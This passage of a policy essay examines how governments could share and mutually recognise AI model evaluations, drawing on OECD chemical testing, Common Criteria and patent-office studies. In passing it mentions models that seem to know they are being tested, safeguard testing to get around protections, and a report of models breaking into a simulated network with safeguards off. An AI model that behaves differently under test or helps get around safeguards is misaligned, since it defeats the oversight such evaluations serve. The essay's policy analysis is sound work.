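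By July, institutes had published their own answers to three of these questions. Singapore wrote about testing systems, Canada about sharing information and France about priorities, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An agreement on common reports would especially need an answer to the question about templates.

### The July 2026 guide

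The Network completed its first common guide in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests that a computer can grade, and it takes evaluators through the work in order:

1. Define the purpose. An evaluator writes down why the test is necessary, exactly which ability it measures and what it leaves out.
2. Choose an existing test. The evaluator checks that it measures the right ability, is neither too easy nor too hard, and has not leaked into the model's training data.
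3. Design the protocol. Scoring should be the same for every model. Instructions may differ between models if the aim is to find out the most that each can do.
4. Draw out the model's abilities. The evaluator tries different instructions and settings on one set of questions and reports results only from another. As a starting point, the guide suggests a handful of questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score.
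5. Write the code. Each version gets its own label, so that anyone can trace a result to the software that produced it.
6. Run the test. The evaluator starts with small trials, then keeps complete records of the model's inputs and outputs, its version, the company that hosted it and every setting.
7. Look for errors. Reading transcripts can reveal broken software, a model that found the answers online, or one that seems to know it is being tested.

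The most useful rule here is probably to tune the instructions on one set of questions and report the score on a different set. If an evaluator adjusts the instructions until the model does well on 100 questions, then reports the score on the same 100, that score partly reflects how long the evaluator kept adjusting.

Most of the guide is advice on what to consider and record. Two institutes could follow all of it and still choose different instructions, numbers of attempts and graders. Governments could see from the records why the scores differed, but the scores would not be comparable.

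### What the guide leaves out

The guide does not cover how to interpret results. This omission fits a procedural agreement, but interpretation involves more than choosing a risk threshold. Before a government can decide whether a danger is acceptable, someone has to determine whether a score of 60 percent on a chemistry test means that the model could help a real attacker. Governments could agree on the answer as a technical matter.

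The guide also excludes agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and a test in which a model attacks a company network is a test of an agent. The Network plans to address agents next.

The guide also excludes safeguard testing, in which evaluators try to get around a model's protections. Without such testing, a government may learn that a model is capable of explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen but not whether an ordinary user could get it to do so.

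The guide also omits human uplift studies, which compare people who use a model with people who have only, say, an internet search. These studies are slow and expensive because they need human volunteers, but they come closest to measuring how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, which a government needs to know to estimate added harm. The guide leaves out "propensity" tests too, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do.

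The Network sensibly chose automated tests, since new evaluators are likely to start with them. But assessing the most severe risks depends heavily on tests the guide excludes. For now, governments have much less shared advice on the tests they would most want to use from another country than on those that are easiest to repeat.

### One model, two honest scores

The joint tests show that scores can differ for legitimate reasons. An invented example illustrates how large the differences can be.

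Suppose a test has 100 hacking tasks. With plain instructions, a model always solves 20 of them, never solves another 40, and has a 20 percent chance of solving each of the remaining 40 on any attempt. Institute A gives the model one attempt at each task and counts only complete solutions. The model's expected score is 20 + (40 × 0.2), or 28.

Institute B writes better instructions, which raise the chance of success on the 40 uncertain tasks to 30 percent per attempt. It allows ten attempts at each and counts a task as solved if any attempt works, so the chance of solving each of these tasks is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. It also gives credit for partial solutions, which adds five tasks.

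| Method | Expected score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Institute A: plain instructions, one attempt, complete solutions only | 28 |
| With Institute B's instructions | 32 |
| With ten attempts as well, counting any success | 59 |
| With partial solutions as well (Institute B's full method) | 64 |

A government that refused any model scoring above 50 would accept this model based on Institute A's score and refuse it based on Institute B's. Most of the difference comes from how Institute B counts its attempts. If it had reported the average over ten attempts, its score before partial credit would have stayed at 32. Neither method is wrong, since a single attempt shows how often an attacker who tries once would succeed, while ten attempts better represent one who can keep trying.

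The example is realistic. In one set of 79 hacking tasks from the July 2025 exercise, one agent solved 45 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other agent did the same with 39.

Even if two institutes both used Institute A's method, chance would make their scores differ by five points or more about one time in five. Averaging ten attempts would make such a gap very rare.

A protocol would have to settle at least the following points.

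| Source of difference | What happened in the joint tests | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and host | Japan and Australia repeated tests on different computing setups to check for an effect | Exact version, host and any compression of the model |
| Instructions | British and American reading scores were 9.4 points apart | One standard set, plus a stated amount of effort to get the best performance |
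| Length limits | They contributed to the gap in mathematics | A limit beyond which more text no longer helps |
| Randomness | Higher temperature hurt one agent but not the other | The setting for each model, chosen on separate tasks |
| Attempts | Agents solved about half of one set of tasks only some of the time | The number, and whether to report an average or any success |
| Grading | AI graders disagreed with people on 15 to 41 percent of agent tasks, depending on the language and grader | Written rules for partial success, and human checks on a sample |
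| Faulty test environments | Agents met software faults on 13 to 40 percent of the hacking tasks they failed | When to repeat or exclude a task |

Instructions are the hardest item to standardize, because wording that suits one model may lower another's score. The best solution would be to report two scores for each model. The first would use standard instructions, so that models can be compared. The second would come from a serious attempt to get the model's best performance, with a minimum number of expert hours and a record of what the experts tried. Governments concerned about misuse should give more weight to the second score.

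### How countries accept each other's chemical tests

Even with a common protocol, a government can't be sure that a foreign institute followed it. Chemical regulators faced this problem decades ago. A company that wanted to sell a pesticide in several countries might have to repeat the same animal studies in each, at great expense.

In 1981 the OECD's members adopted a binding decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical under the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data for their own safety assessments. Several countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have since joined the system.

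The test guidelines are specific. For example, the standard test of whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria requires at least five strains of bacteria and at least five concentrations of the chemical. Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory runs a study rather than the science. Someone must approve a written plan before work begins, one person must take responsibility for the whole study, staff who did not take part must check it, and the laboratory must keep the raw data.

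Regulators had good reason to insist on this. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which did a large share of the country's toxicology testing, had falsified results. The chemicals' manufacturers had paid for the studies, as they usually still do. Regulators can use company-funded studies because each member has an authority that inspects its laboratories, and inspectors from other countries review that authority about once every ten years. A regulator that doubts a study can ask the authority in the laboratory's country to audit it.

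Members have to accept the data, but not the conclusion that a chemical is safe. The EU withdrew approval for the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because it was contaminating groundwater, while the United States kept it on the market.

In 2019 the OECD estimated that the system saves governments and companies about €309 million a year after costs. The OECD runs the system itself, and its estimate depends on assumptions about how many tests countries would otherwise have repeated. The system goes much further than the PCT, which lets patent offices repeat the shared search.

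### How recognition of IT security certificates shrank

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A vendor describes what its product protects against and pays a licensed laboratory to check. A national certification body oversees the laboratory and issues a certificate. Under an arrangement that began in 1998 with Canada, France, Germany, the UK and the United States, members recognize one another's certificates. About thirty countries now take part, though some accept certificates without issuing any.

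The standard has seven assurance levels, which describe how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. Members originally recognized certificates up to level 4. Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002 and still needed security patches afterward. Vendors could also write their own security claims, so two firewalls with the same level might have passed quite different tests.

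In 2014 the members narrowed the arrangement to make evaluations more comparable, easier to repeat and less expensive. They now recognize certificates up to level 2 for any product, but up to level 4 only for products that meet a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed set of requirements and tests that governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognize higher levels among themselves, particularly for smart cards, on which their laboratories had long worked together.

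Members may also decline to recognize a certificate for systems that protect classified information, so governments have kept the right to do their own checks where a mistake would harm them most.

Governments agreed on specific tests for chemicals and recognized the results. For IT security, they first recognized a broad label, then limited recognition to products for which they had specific tests. An AI agreement should follow the chemical model from the start and extend recognition one test protocol at a time. If governments made a general promise to respect the findings of any member's institute, they would probably abandon it at the first serious disagreement.

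### Who would check the evaluators

| | Chemicals | IT security | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common method | Detailed guideline for each test | Common standard, with detailed profiles for some products | General guide to automated tests |
| Who checks the testers | National inspectors | National certification bodies | No common system |
| Who checks those authorities | Inspectors from other members | Experts from other members | Nobody |
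| What members must accept | Test data | Certificates, within limits | Nothing |
| What stays national | The safety decision | Classified uses and the decision to buy | Everything |

Each government could name an authority to license evaluators, whether they were public institutes, companies or nonprofits. That authority should not run the tests itself, or it would be inspecting its own work. Countries where only one institute has enough expertise for either job would need to separate the two roles, and could borrow inspectors from other members until they did.

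AI has one advantage over chemistry, because an authority could give every evaluator an identical copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and compare their scores on a standard test. An evaluator whose score fell well outside the usual range would have to find out why before testing anything important. The 2024 pilot did this by accident when Singapore's first mathematics score was more than six points below the American one and the institutes found the cause by comparing their records. A regular exercise would cost little and would also give members who seldom run models a reason to practice.

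The main obstacle is that a test for AI models can become too easy within months, whereas OECD test guidelines take years to write and remain useful for decades. Members could keep the rules for running and recording tests stable while a technical committee replaced the questions. Recognition of a result would then depend on whether the evaluator had followed the current version of the test.

### The access evaluators need

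A licensed evaluator still needs access to the model, and how much depends on the evaluation. For simple automated tests, evaluators only need to be able to send the model questions. To learn whether a model has a dangerous ability behind its safeguards, they need a version without those safeguards. To assess how a developer uses models internally, they need to see its systems and talk to its staff.

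Developers have recently begun to allow this by embedding evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require some redactions.

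OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, gives each an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Having several organizations makes it more likely that one will notice what another missed. But a problem that falls between their scopes may be nobody's responsibility, and a delay could make a finding useless to a government about to make a decision.

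More than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations have signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets out what embedding should involve. They want evaluators to be independent of the company, come from several organizations, publish their methods and findings, be protected from retaliation, and see what senior staff doing similar work can see. They would allow redactions only for a limited time and to protect particular interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

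Who pays for evaluations is a separate problem. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the organization accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access and tokens. This keeps METR independent of the companies' money but not of their goodwill, since a developer could stop providing access. A law requiring access would remove that weakness. Chemical companies pay for their own tests under a system of inspections, so payment by developers need not disqualify an evaluator if someone other than the developer licenses it and the fee does not depend on the result.

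Embedding evaluators in companies strengthens the case for governments to rely on each other's findings. A developer can run the same automated test for ten countries with little extra work, but it is unlikely to host ten teams with access to its most sensitive systems. Most governments will therefore have to use the findings of a team they did not choose. Those findings will also be hard to check, because no one can repeat the team's conversations with the company's staff.

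One evaluator can apply the same approach to several companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave it access to their most capable internal models. By contrast, OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes earlier arrangements in which outside teams applied their own methods. Letting evaluators choose their own methods helps them find problems that nobody anticipated, but it makes the results hard for governments to compare. Governments need both standardized and open-ended testing, and should formally recognize only the standardized part.

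### Sharing secret and dangerous results

Some results are dangerous to publish. A transcript of a model designing a weapon might contain the design. Published test questions can also end up in a model's training data, and a high score on them then means little. Canada's institute recommends openness about the purpose and method of a test while withholding details such as datasets on weapons or ways around safeguards.

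Commercial secrets are harder to handle because the company has an interest in defining them broadly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

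That right is worth copying because it lets readers tell how much they are taking on trust. But a government that has to make a decision needs more. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion.

Both older systems share more with governments than with the public. Chemical regulators receive complete studies and protect the trade secrets in them. Under the Common Criteria, the laboratory gives its detailed findings in confidence to the body that issues the certificate, and the public sees a short certification report. Foreign governments usually rely on that body's judgement without seeing the findings, which may be one reason they later limited which certificates they would recognize.

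A common AI report would give the public a summary with marked redactions, and governments the full record in confidence. For the most sensitive results, an agreement could add two more kinds of access:

- Officials with security clearance could read the most sensitive transcripts at the institute that held them, without taking copies.
- A government with doubts could send its own test for that institute to run, and receive the result without ever handling the model.

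The last option would be especially useful for countries without the computing power or legal authority to test a model themselves. It would also let a government keep its questions from the developer if the host institute ran the model on its own computers.

Developers will object that some governments might use shared information to help their own companies. This concern is reasonable for training methods and computing plans, which competitors could use, but much weaker for test scores. A company that learns a rival's model can break into a network does not learn how to build such a model. An agreement could therefore protect information about how developers make their models while requiring them to share what evaluators find the models can do.

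## Leaving the decision to each country

Economists who tracked inventions examined by more than one patent office found that the offices reached conflicting decisions on nearly a third of them. These conflicts do limited harm because each patent decision applies only in the office's own jurisdiction. When countries disagree over an AI model, however, people can be exposed to a model that their own government refused to approve.

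### How often patent offices disagree

Overall grant rates are a poor way to compare offices, because each office receives different applications. Economists therefore compare matched applications, which cover the same invention at several offices. Jensen, Palangkaraya and Webster (2005), in *Patent Application Outcomes across the Trilateral Patent Offices*, took about 70,000 inventions that the US office had patented and looked up what happened to them in Europe and Japan. The inventors had first applied between 1990 and 1995, without using the PCT.

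By late 2004 the EPO had granted 72.4 percent of these applications and rejected 3.8 percent. Japan's office had granted 44.5 percent and rejected 14.6 percent. The remaining applicants had withdrawn or were still waiting. Both offices had ruled on 34,607 of the inventions and agreed on about 78 percent of them. In nine out of ten disagreements, the EPO granted the patent and Japan's office refused it.

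Jensen, Palangkaraya and Webster (2008), in *Application Pendency Times and Outcomes across Four Patent Offices*, added Australia and followed 9,618 inventions, again all patented in the United States.

| Office | Granted | Rejected | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 85.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 1.7% |
| EPO | 73.4% | 4.1% | 17.4% | 5.1% |
| Japan | 42.6% | 14.8% | 29.4% | 13.3% |

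Ranking the patent offices by strictness does not explain all the differences in their decisions. Australia looks lenient and Japan strict, yet 1.0 percent of the inventions were rejected by Australia and granted by Japan, and 2.3 percent were rejected by Australia and granted by the EPO. Both samples leave out every invention that the US office turned down, so they cannot show cases in which the US office was the strictest.

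### Different standards and mistakes

Two patent offices can disagree about the same invention because one demands more of an invention, or because an examiner misapplied the office's own standard. *Low-quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder* (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) separated these causes, using a sample of 408,133 inventions filed between 2000 and 2006 with at least two of the five largest offices (Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China).

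Their statistical model gives each invention a hidden merit score, *c*, which is the same at every office, and each office a standard, *τ*. Leaving aside adjustments for factors such as whether the applicant is local, an office should grant a patent when *c* is at least *τ*. Examiners vary, so the model adds a random term, *ε*, and the office actually grants when *c* + *ε* is at least *τ*. A decision counts as a mistake if *ε* reversed the result that the office's own standard required.

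With China's standard set at zero, the estimated standards were 0.90 for the United States, 1.21 for South Korea, 1.84 for the EPO and 2.40 for Japan. An invention with a merit of 1.5 should therefore get a patent in China, the United States and South Korea but not from the EPO or Japan. A refusal by the US office would be a mistake, while a refusal by Japan's office would follow from its higher standard.

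Offices reached conflicting decisions on 31.3 percent of the inventions. For 20.8 percent of the inventions, the offices disagreed even though each had followed its own standard. For the other 10.5 percent, at least one office had not followed its standard. Different standards thus account for about two-thirds of the disagreement and mistakes for about one-third.

Japan's patent office was the strictest, but it granted more patents by mistake. Judged by each office's own standard, about 9.5 percent of Japan's patents should have been refused, compared with 1.2 percent of US patents. Japan's rate was higher because a stricter standard disqualifies more inventions, which gives examiners more chances to grant one in error.

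These estimates have two weaknesses. First, a "standard" in this model includes anything an office does consistently, such as excluding certain subject matter by law. Second, the model can detect a mistake only when offices disagree. If all five overlooked the same journal article, it would record five correct decisions. Agreement among AI institutes that used the same flawed test would be similarly misleading.

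### Applicants who give up

Many patent applications fail without a refusal. In the 70,000-invention sample, applicants withdrew 29.7 percent of the Japanese applications, nearly all without ever requesting an examination. At the time, Japan gave applicants seven years to request one, long enough to find out whether a product would sell.

These withdrawals can look like bias. Jensen and colleagues examined inventions that both the US office and the EPO had patented. Japan's patent office granted 69.9 percent of the ones first filed in Japan but 40.3 percent of the ones first filed in Germany. It rejected almost the same share of each group (12.3 and 12.9 percent), and most of the gap came from German applicants who withdrew their applications.

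van Pottelsberghe and Petit (2026), in *Why Patent Applications Fail*, tried to measure how often this happens. Research assistants read the correspondence in 4,590 applications, which covered 1,530 inventions at the EPO and the Japanese and US offices. If an applicant withdrew when the examiner had no outstanding objection, the study classed the failure as economic. If the objections were moderate, it did so only when the applicant had answered them and then withdrawn before hearing back.

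By this method, about a third of the 1,568 failures were economic, though the share ranges from 22 to 43 percent depending on how tightly "economic" is defined. By office, the share was 47 percent at the EPO, 29 percent in Japan and 21 percent in the United States. The EPO granted 62 percent of the applications, compared with 71 percent at the US office, but it had the lowest failure rate once economic withdrawals are excluded: 20 percent of applications, against 23 percent in the United States and 25 percent in Japan.

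The finding casts some doubt on the high standard that de Rassenfosse and colleagues attribute to the EPO. They counted an application as refused if the applicant withdrew after a search report that challenged the invention, and some of those applicants may have just lost interest. But van Pottelsberghe and Petit had to infer motives from letters, and an applicant facing a long argument with an examiner may give up because of both the objections and the cost.

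The same problem affects research on whether offices favor their own nationals, which the Paris Convention forbids. Earlier studies typically found that foreign applicants were about 10 percent less likely to get a patent. In *Global Patent Systems*, Petit, van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie and Gimeno-Fabra (2021) built a database of 2,400 inventions and kept 1,693 after cleaning. They compared the examiners' work as well as their decisions. They counted the technical fields examiners searched and the patents and other documents they cited, and calculated the share of citations that came at the start.

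Foreign applications again succeeded less often, by 9 to 13 percentage points, but the examiners did not search them more aggressively. Petit and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of national bias in the examination process. Their measures support a narrower conclusion, since an examiner could judge a foreign application more severely without searching it harder. One of the three researchers also worked for the EPO, whose conduct they were testing.

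No study has measured standards, mistakes and applicants' choices in the same sample, but separate studies allow a rough estimate. Van Pottelsberghe and Petit looked at applications that failed at one office but were granted by the other two, and attributed 41 percent of the failures to economic reasons. If the rest divide between standards and mistakes as de Rassenfosse and colleagues found, about four in ten such failures come from the applicant's choice, four from a stricter standard and two from a mistake. The studies cover different offices and define refusal differently, so these proportions could easily be wrong by one or two in ten.

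For AI, this suggests that each government's notice of its decision should record whether it refused a model, the developer withdrew it, or the developer never offered it. Otherwise a country that developers avoid for commercial reasons will look strict. The notice should also give the threshold and the test result behind the decision, so that other governments can tell whether the decision reflects a different standard or an error.

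### Reasons to let countries differ

Jensen and colleagues have argued both for and against uniform decisions. In their 2008 study, they argue that offices should reach the same decision because a company that applies to nine separate offices faces 512 possible combinations of grants and refusals, which makes investment harder to plan. AI developers could fairly make the same complaint.

A 2005 study gives reasons for caution about a common patent standard. Nobody knows which country's standard is the right one, and a common standard might end up matching the most lenient. Countries would no longer be free to change their own rules in response to unforeseen events. Poorer countries could bear the cost of enforcing foreigners' patents while owning few themselves.

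Most of this also applies to AI. A country whose hospitals run old software has more to lose from a model that is good at hacking, while a country with few doctors may have more to gain from one that is good at medicine. Their governments could understand the evidence perfectly and sensibly make different decisions. National control also lets a government react to an accident without first persuading every other member.

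Separate decisions can also stop one government's mistake from spreading. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that when patent offices share work to speed up applications, they may pass one office's wrong decision on to the others. Deciding separately does not help if the governments relied on the same faulty evaluation.

The arguments for leaving the decision to each country are strongest for risks that a country imposes mainly on itself, such as bad advice from a medical chatbot licensed for local use. They are much weaker when people in other countries bear the risk.

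### One score in five countries

Suppose an AI model scores 60 out of 100 on a shared hacking test. Countries A, B and C refuse any model that scores above 20, 40 and 50 respectively, so they refuse it. Countries D and E have limits of 70 and 90, so they accept it.

Suppose also that the model would add $100 million a year to the damage from cyberattacks if every attacker in the five countries had it. Each country has a fifth of the attackers, who attack all five countries equally. The table compares the results when three countries refuse and two accept, for a patent and for two ways of releasing the model.

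| | Patent | Locally licensed AI service | Model with downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the acceptance takes effect | D and E | D and E | Everywhere |
| Attackers who get the model | Not applicable | Those in D and E | All |
| Added damage in all five countries | None | $40 million | $100 million |
| Added damage in country A | None | $8 million | $20 million |
| What A's refusal achieves | Anyone in A may use the invention | Prevents $20 million of damage, $4 million of it in A | Almost nothing |

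D and E's decision on a patent affects only D and E. With the licensed service, A's refusal does some good, although A still suffers attacks from D and E. With downloadable weights, every attacker can get the model once one country accepts it. A's law may still stop local companies from using the model openly, but that would reduce A's benefits much more than its risks.

The licensed service is less secure in practice than it appears in the table, since attackers can disguise their location or steal an account. But the developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model if it proves more dangerous than expected. By contrast, nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. Governments with different thresholds therefore have much more reason to consult one another before a developer releases weights than before it opens a service.

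The example also shows why governments may accept too much risk even when the model is a service. If A accepted the model after all, damage would rise by $20 million across the five countries but by only $4 million in A. A government that cared only about its own country would accept the model if it brought that country $5 million.

### Matching forms and matching limits

Game theorists distinguish between coordination problems, in which everyone gains by doing the same thing, and dilemmas, in which each gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. Common reporting forms mostly solve coordination problems. In the table below, two countries choose between forms X and Y, and each cell gives Country 1's gain and then Country 2's.

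| | Country 2 uses form X | Country 2 uses form Y |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 uses form X | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Country 1 uses form Y | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Country 1 prefers form X and Country 2 prefers form Y, perhaps because each designed its own. They may argue about which to use, but each would rather adopt the other's form than have two. Once they have agreed, neither gains by leaving, so the agreement needs little enforcement.

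Risk thresholds can produce a dilemma when each country sets its own. Suppose there are two countries, and a country that accepts a riskier model gains 3 units of investment but does 2 units of damage to itself and 2 to the other. Each country is then better off by 1 if it accepts, whatever the other does, but if both accept, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had.

| | Country 2 is strict | Country 2 is lax |
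|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is strict | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Country 1 is lax | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If Country 2 is strict, Country 1 gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. If Country 2 is lax, Country 1 gets −1 by being lax and −2 by being strict. Country 1 therefore does better by being lax in either case, and so does Country 2. Each ends up with −1, although each would have had 0 if both had been strict.

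Suppose accepting a model gains a country *g* but does *h* in damage to each of *n* countries, including that one. The country benefits from accepting if *g* is greater than *h*, but the group loses if *g* is less than *n* × *h*. In the five-country example, any gain between $4 million and $20 million would create this conflict. The range widens as more countries are exposed.

Giving both governments the same accurate test report would not change these numbers. They could agree on how much damage they were doing to each other and still continue. Downloadable weights make the problem worse because the first release does nearly all the damage. A second country that then refused the model would lose the investment and protect almost nobody.

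Jensen and colleagues explain that each country benefits from making patents easy for its own inventors to get and hard for foreigners, but all countries lose if everyone does this. Countries responded by agreeing not to discriminate, which limits national choice but addresses a problem that a common application form would not have solved.

### When shared evidence helps

Shared evidence can still change a government's decision if the government has underestimated the danger to its own people. In the second table, suppose new tests show that each acceptance does 4 units of damage to each country, not 2. Accepting the model would then harm a country by more than the 3 it gains, so it would do better to be strict whatever the other country did. Sharing evidence helps when the damage at home is large and the evidence is convincing, but not when most of the victims live elsewhere.

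A strict country can also use the evidence to put pressure on the developer's other business, for example by keeping its other products out of the market until it makes the dangerous model safer for everyone. Refusing the dangerous model alone is not enough, since the payoffs in the table already include that refusal. If the added pressure lowered a lax country's payoff against a strict partner by 2, from 1 to −1, the lax country would do better to be strict.

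But if both countries are lax, neither excludes the other's products, and neither gains by becoming strict alone. The threat of exclusion thus turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, in which each country will be strict if it expects the other to be. Common reports help because they give several countries the same grounds for acting at the same time.

Threatening to deny market access is a strong threat when the strict countries buy a lot from the developer and the developer controls who can use the model. The EU could credibly make this threat, but a small country acting alone could not. The threat has little force against a developer that gives away its model's weights, sells mainly at home or works for its own country's military. Carrying it out also hurts the strict country, which gives up useful products and may face retaliation.

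Publication can make lax decisions politically riskier. A minister who accepts a model after five institutes have reported the same danger will find it harder to claim ignorance when something goes wrong. This pressure works best when the public can read the main findings, voters or courts can hold the government to account, and the country's own people would suffer some of the harm. Allies can apply similar pressure in private if they have the full report.

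But crude comparisons could put the pressure on the wrong government. Van Pottelsberghe and Petit found that much of the EPO's low grant rate, long taken as a sign of rigor, came from applicants who gave up. Counting the AI models each country refused would be no more reliable. A country might refuse few because developers fixed their models before applying, or because it never asked hard questions.

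Finally, different thresholds let governments learn from experience. If D accepts a model and A refuses it, both can later compare attacks, accidents and benefits. They would need to record incidents in the same way and allow for other differences between the countries. They also have to be able to stop the experiment. A licensed tutoring service would be a good candidate, but a model that might help someone start a pandemic would not, since the pandemic could reach A as quickly as D. Once a model's weights are public, A is no longer much of a comparison, because people there can use the model too.

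### A cyber result from December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which every government interested in frontier AI could read. It reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

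AISI had not planted a way into the network, so the models had to find their own. The test was still easier than a real attack in some respects, because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results therefore do not reflect how the models perform in public use, where the safeguards are on.

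Governments could accept this result and still disagree about what it implies. A government whose threshold is based on what a model can do would treat 12 successes in 12 runs as close to the worst possible score. Another might care about what customers can get the product to do, and would need to know how well the safeguards work. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a clear improvement, but the figure measures refusals of individual requests, not the chance that a persistent attacker eventually gets help, and it applies to GPT-6 Astra rather than its successor.

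The table shows what the existing rules would require once an authority had the finding, assuming that GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds the laws' compute thresholds. A leading model in late 2026 is likely to exceed them.

| Jurisdiction | What the finding would require | Power to restrict the model because of it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | OpenAI must keep assessing and reducing the risk, and update its report if the finding undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable | Yes. The Commission can require safeguards, restriction or withdrawal, but no score triggers this automatically |
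| California | No incident notice, since a test result is not an incident. OpenAI must keep to its own safety framework | None in its AI safety law |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing yet. Duties similar to California's begin in 2027 | None in their AI safety laws |
| South Korea | OpenAI must manage the risk and submit the results to the ministry | The ministry can order it to correct a breach of the law, but the law sets no limit on hacking ability |
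| Japan | Nothing specific. The government can investigate and give advice | None in its AI law, which has no penalties |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific. It has no law on frontier models | None specific to frontier models |
| China | Little, because OpenAI does not offer its models there | Authorities can block foreign services that break Chinese rules |

No jurisdiction in the table has a rule under which this score leads to a refusal. The EU comes closest, because the Commission could evaluate the model itself and act on a serious concern. AISI considers the result consistent with the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gave both models, but regulators cannot tell from the result whether the safeguards are good enough.

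The timing also limited what governments could do with the finding. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so a government that learned of the result on 1 December could ask for changes to the product but could no longer consider the result before release.

Britain's most visible response was defensive. Its National Cyber Security Centre argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organizations. According to Constantin, it told them to reassess their resilience. A country can follow this advice whatever other governments decide, and the advice would still help if a model with downloadable weights reached the same level. But repairing old systems takes money and skilled staff, so countries with few security specialists could be much less able than Britain to act on the same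 warning.

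## Bringing states in and running the common body

The PCT began operating in June 1978 with 18 members, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and now has 159. An AI agreement would have a harder start. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026, the nearest thing to such an agreement, so governments that want to go further must decide whether to begin without them. Those governments also need a legal form, a common office and money to run it.

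### How the PCT gained its members

Any member of the Paris Convention could join the PCT, but the drafters did not want it to take effect with only countries that hardly used patents. Article 63 therefore required ratification by eight countries, at least four of which had substantial patent activity, such as more than 40,000 applications a year. Seven of the 18 early members were African countries that already shared a regional patent office.

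Countries could also join in part. The United States accepted the shared search in 1978 but stayed out of the optional preliminary examination until 1987. Japan joined later in 1978, China in 1994 and India in 1998. China had to accept rules others wrote, but its patent office became a searching authority straight away. Chinese residents now file more international applications than residents of any other country.

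Some of this growth came from the pressure of substantive agreements outside the procedural treaty and had little to do with the treaty's merits. From 1995, World Trade Organization rules required most members to offer patents in nearly every field of technology, and several US trade agreements oblige the other country to join the PCT. AI has no equivalent of those trade rules.

An AI agreement could copy the PCT's condition for entry into force. For example, it might take effect once eight governments had joined, provided that at least three of them either hosted a developer above the coverage trigger or had a market that such developers could not easily give up.

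### What the Paris Declaration's signatories promised

According to Government.nl, the governments that signed on 9 November 2026 were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Besides the United States and China, the absentees include India, Germany, the EU as an institution, Google, Meta and xAI. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the text, although the US government did not.

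| Subject | What signatories promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk, with shared standards and tools | Who writes it, and by when |
| Publication | Non-sensitive findings in a standardized format, and a public repository | Who decides what is sensitive, and who runs the repository |
| Safety standards | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent evaluation | The standards themselves |
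| Incidents | They "recognize the value" of aligned classes and timely sharing | Whether they need a mechanism for cooperation at all |
| Developers' duties | Disclosure of capabilities and known risks; a means of shutting down models under their control | How far to support outside evaluators, which depends on what is "appropriate and proportionate" |
| Whistleblowers | Secure, confidential channels, which governments will provide | Whether a warning given in one country reaches others |

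The promises on evaluation and publication are fairly firm. Signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help, although the same passage calls rapid alert systems essential. These priorities are backwards because attack warnings are more urgent than test protocols, which can wait six months.

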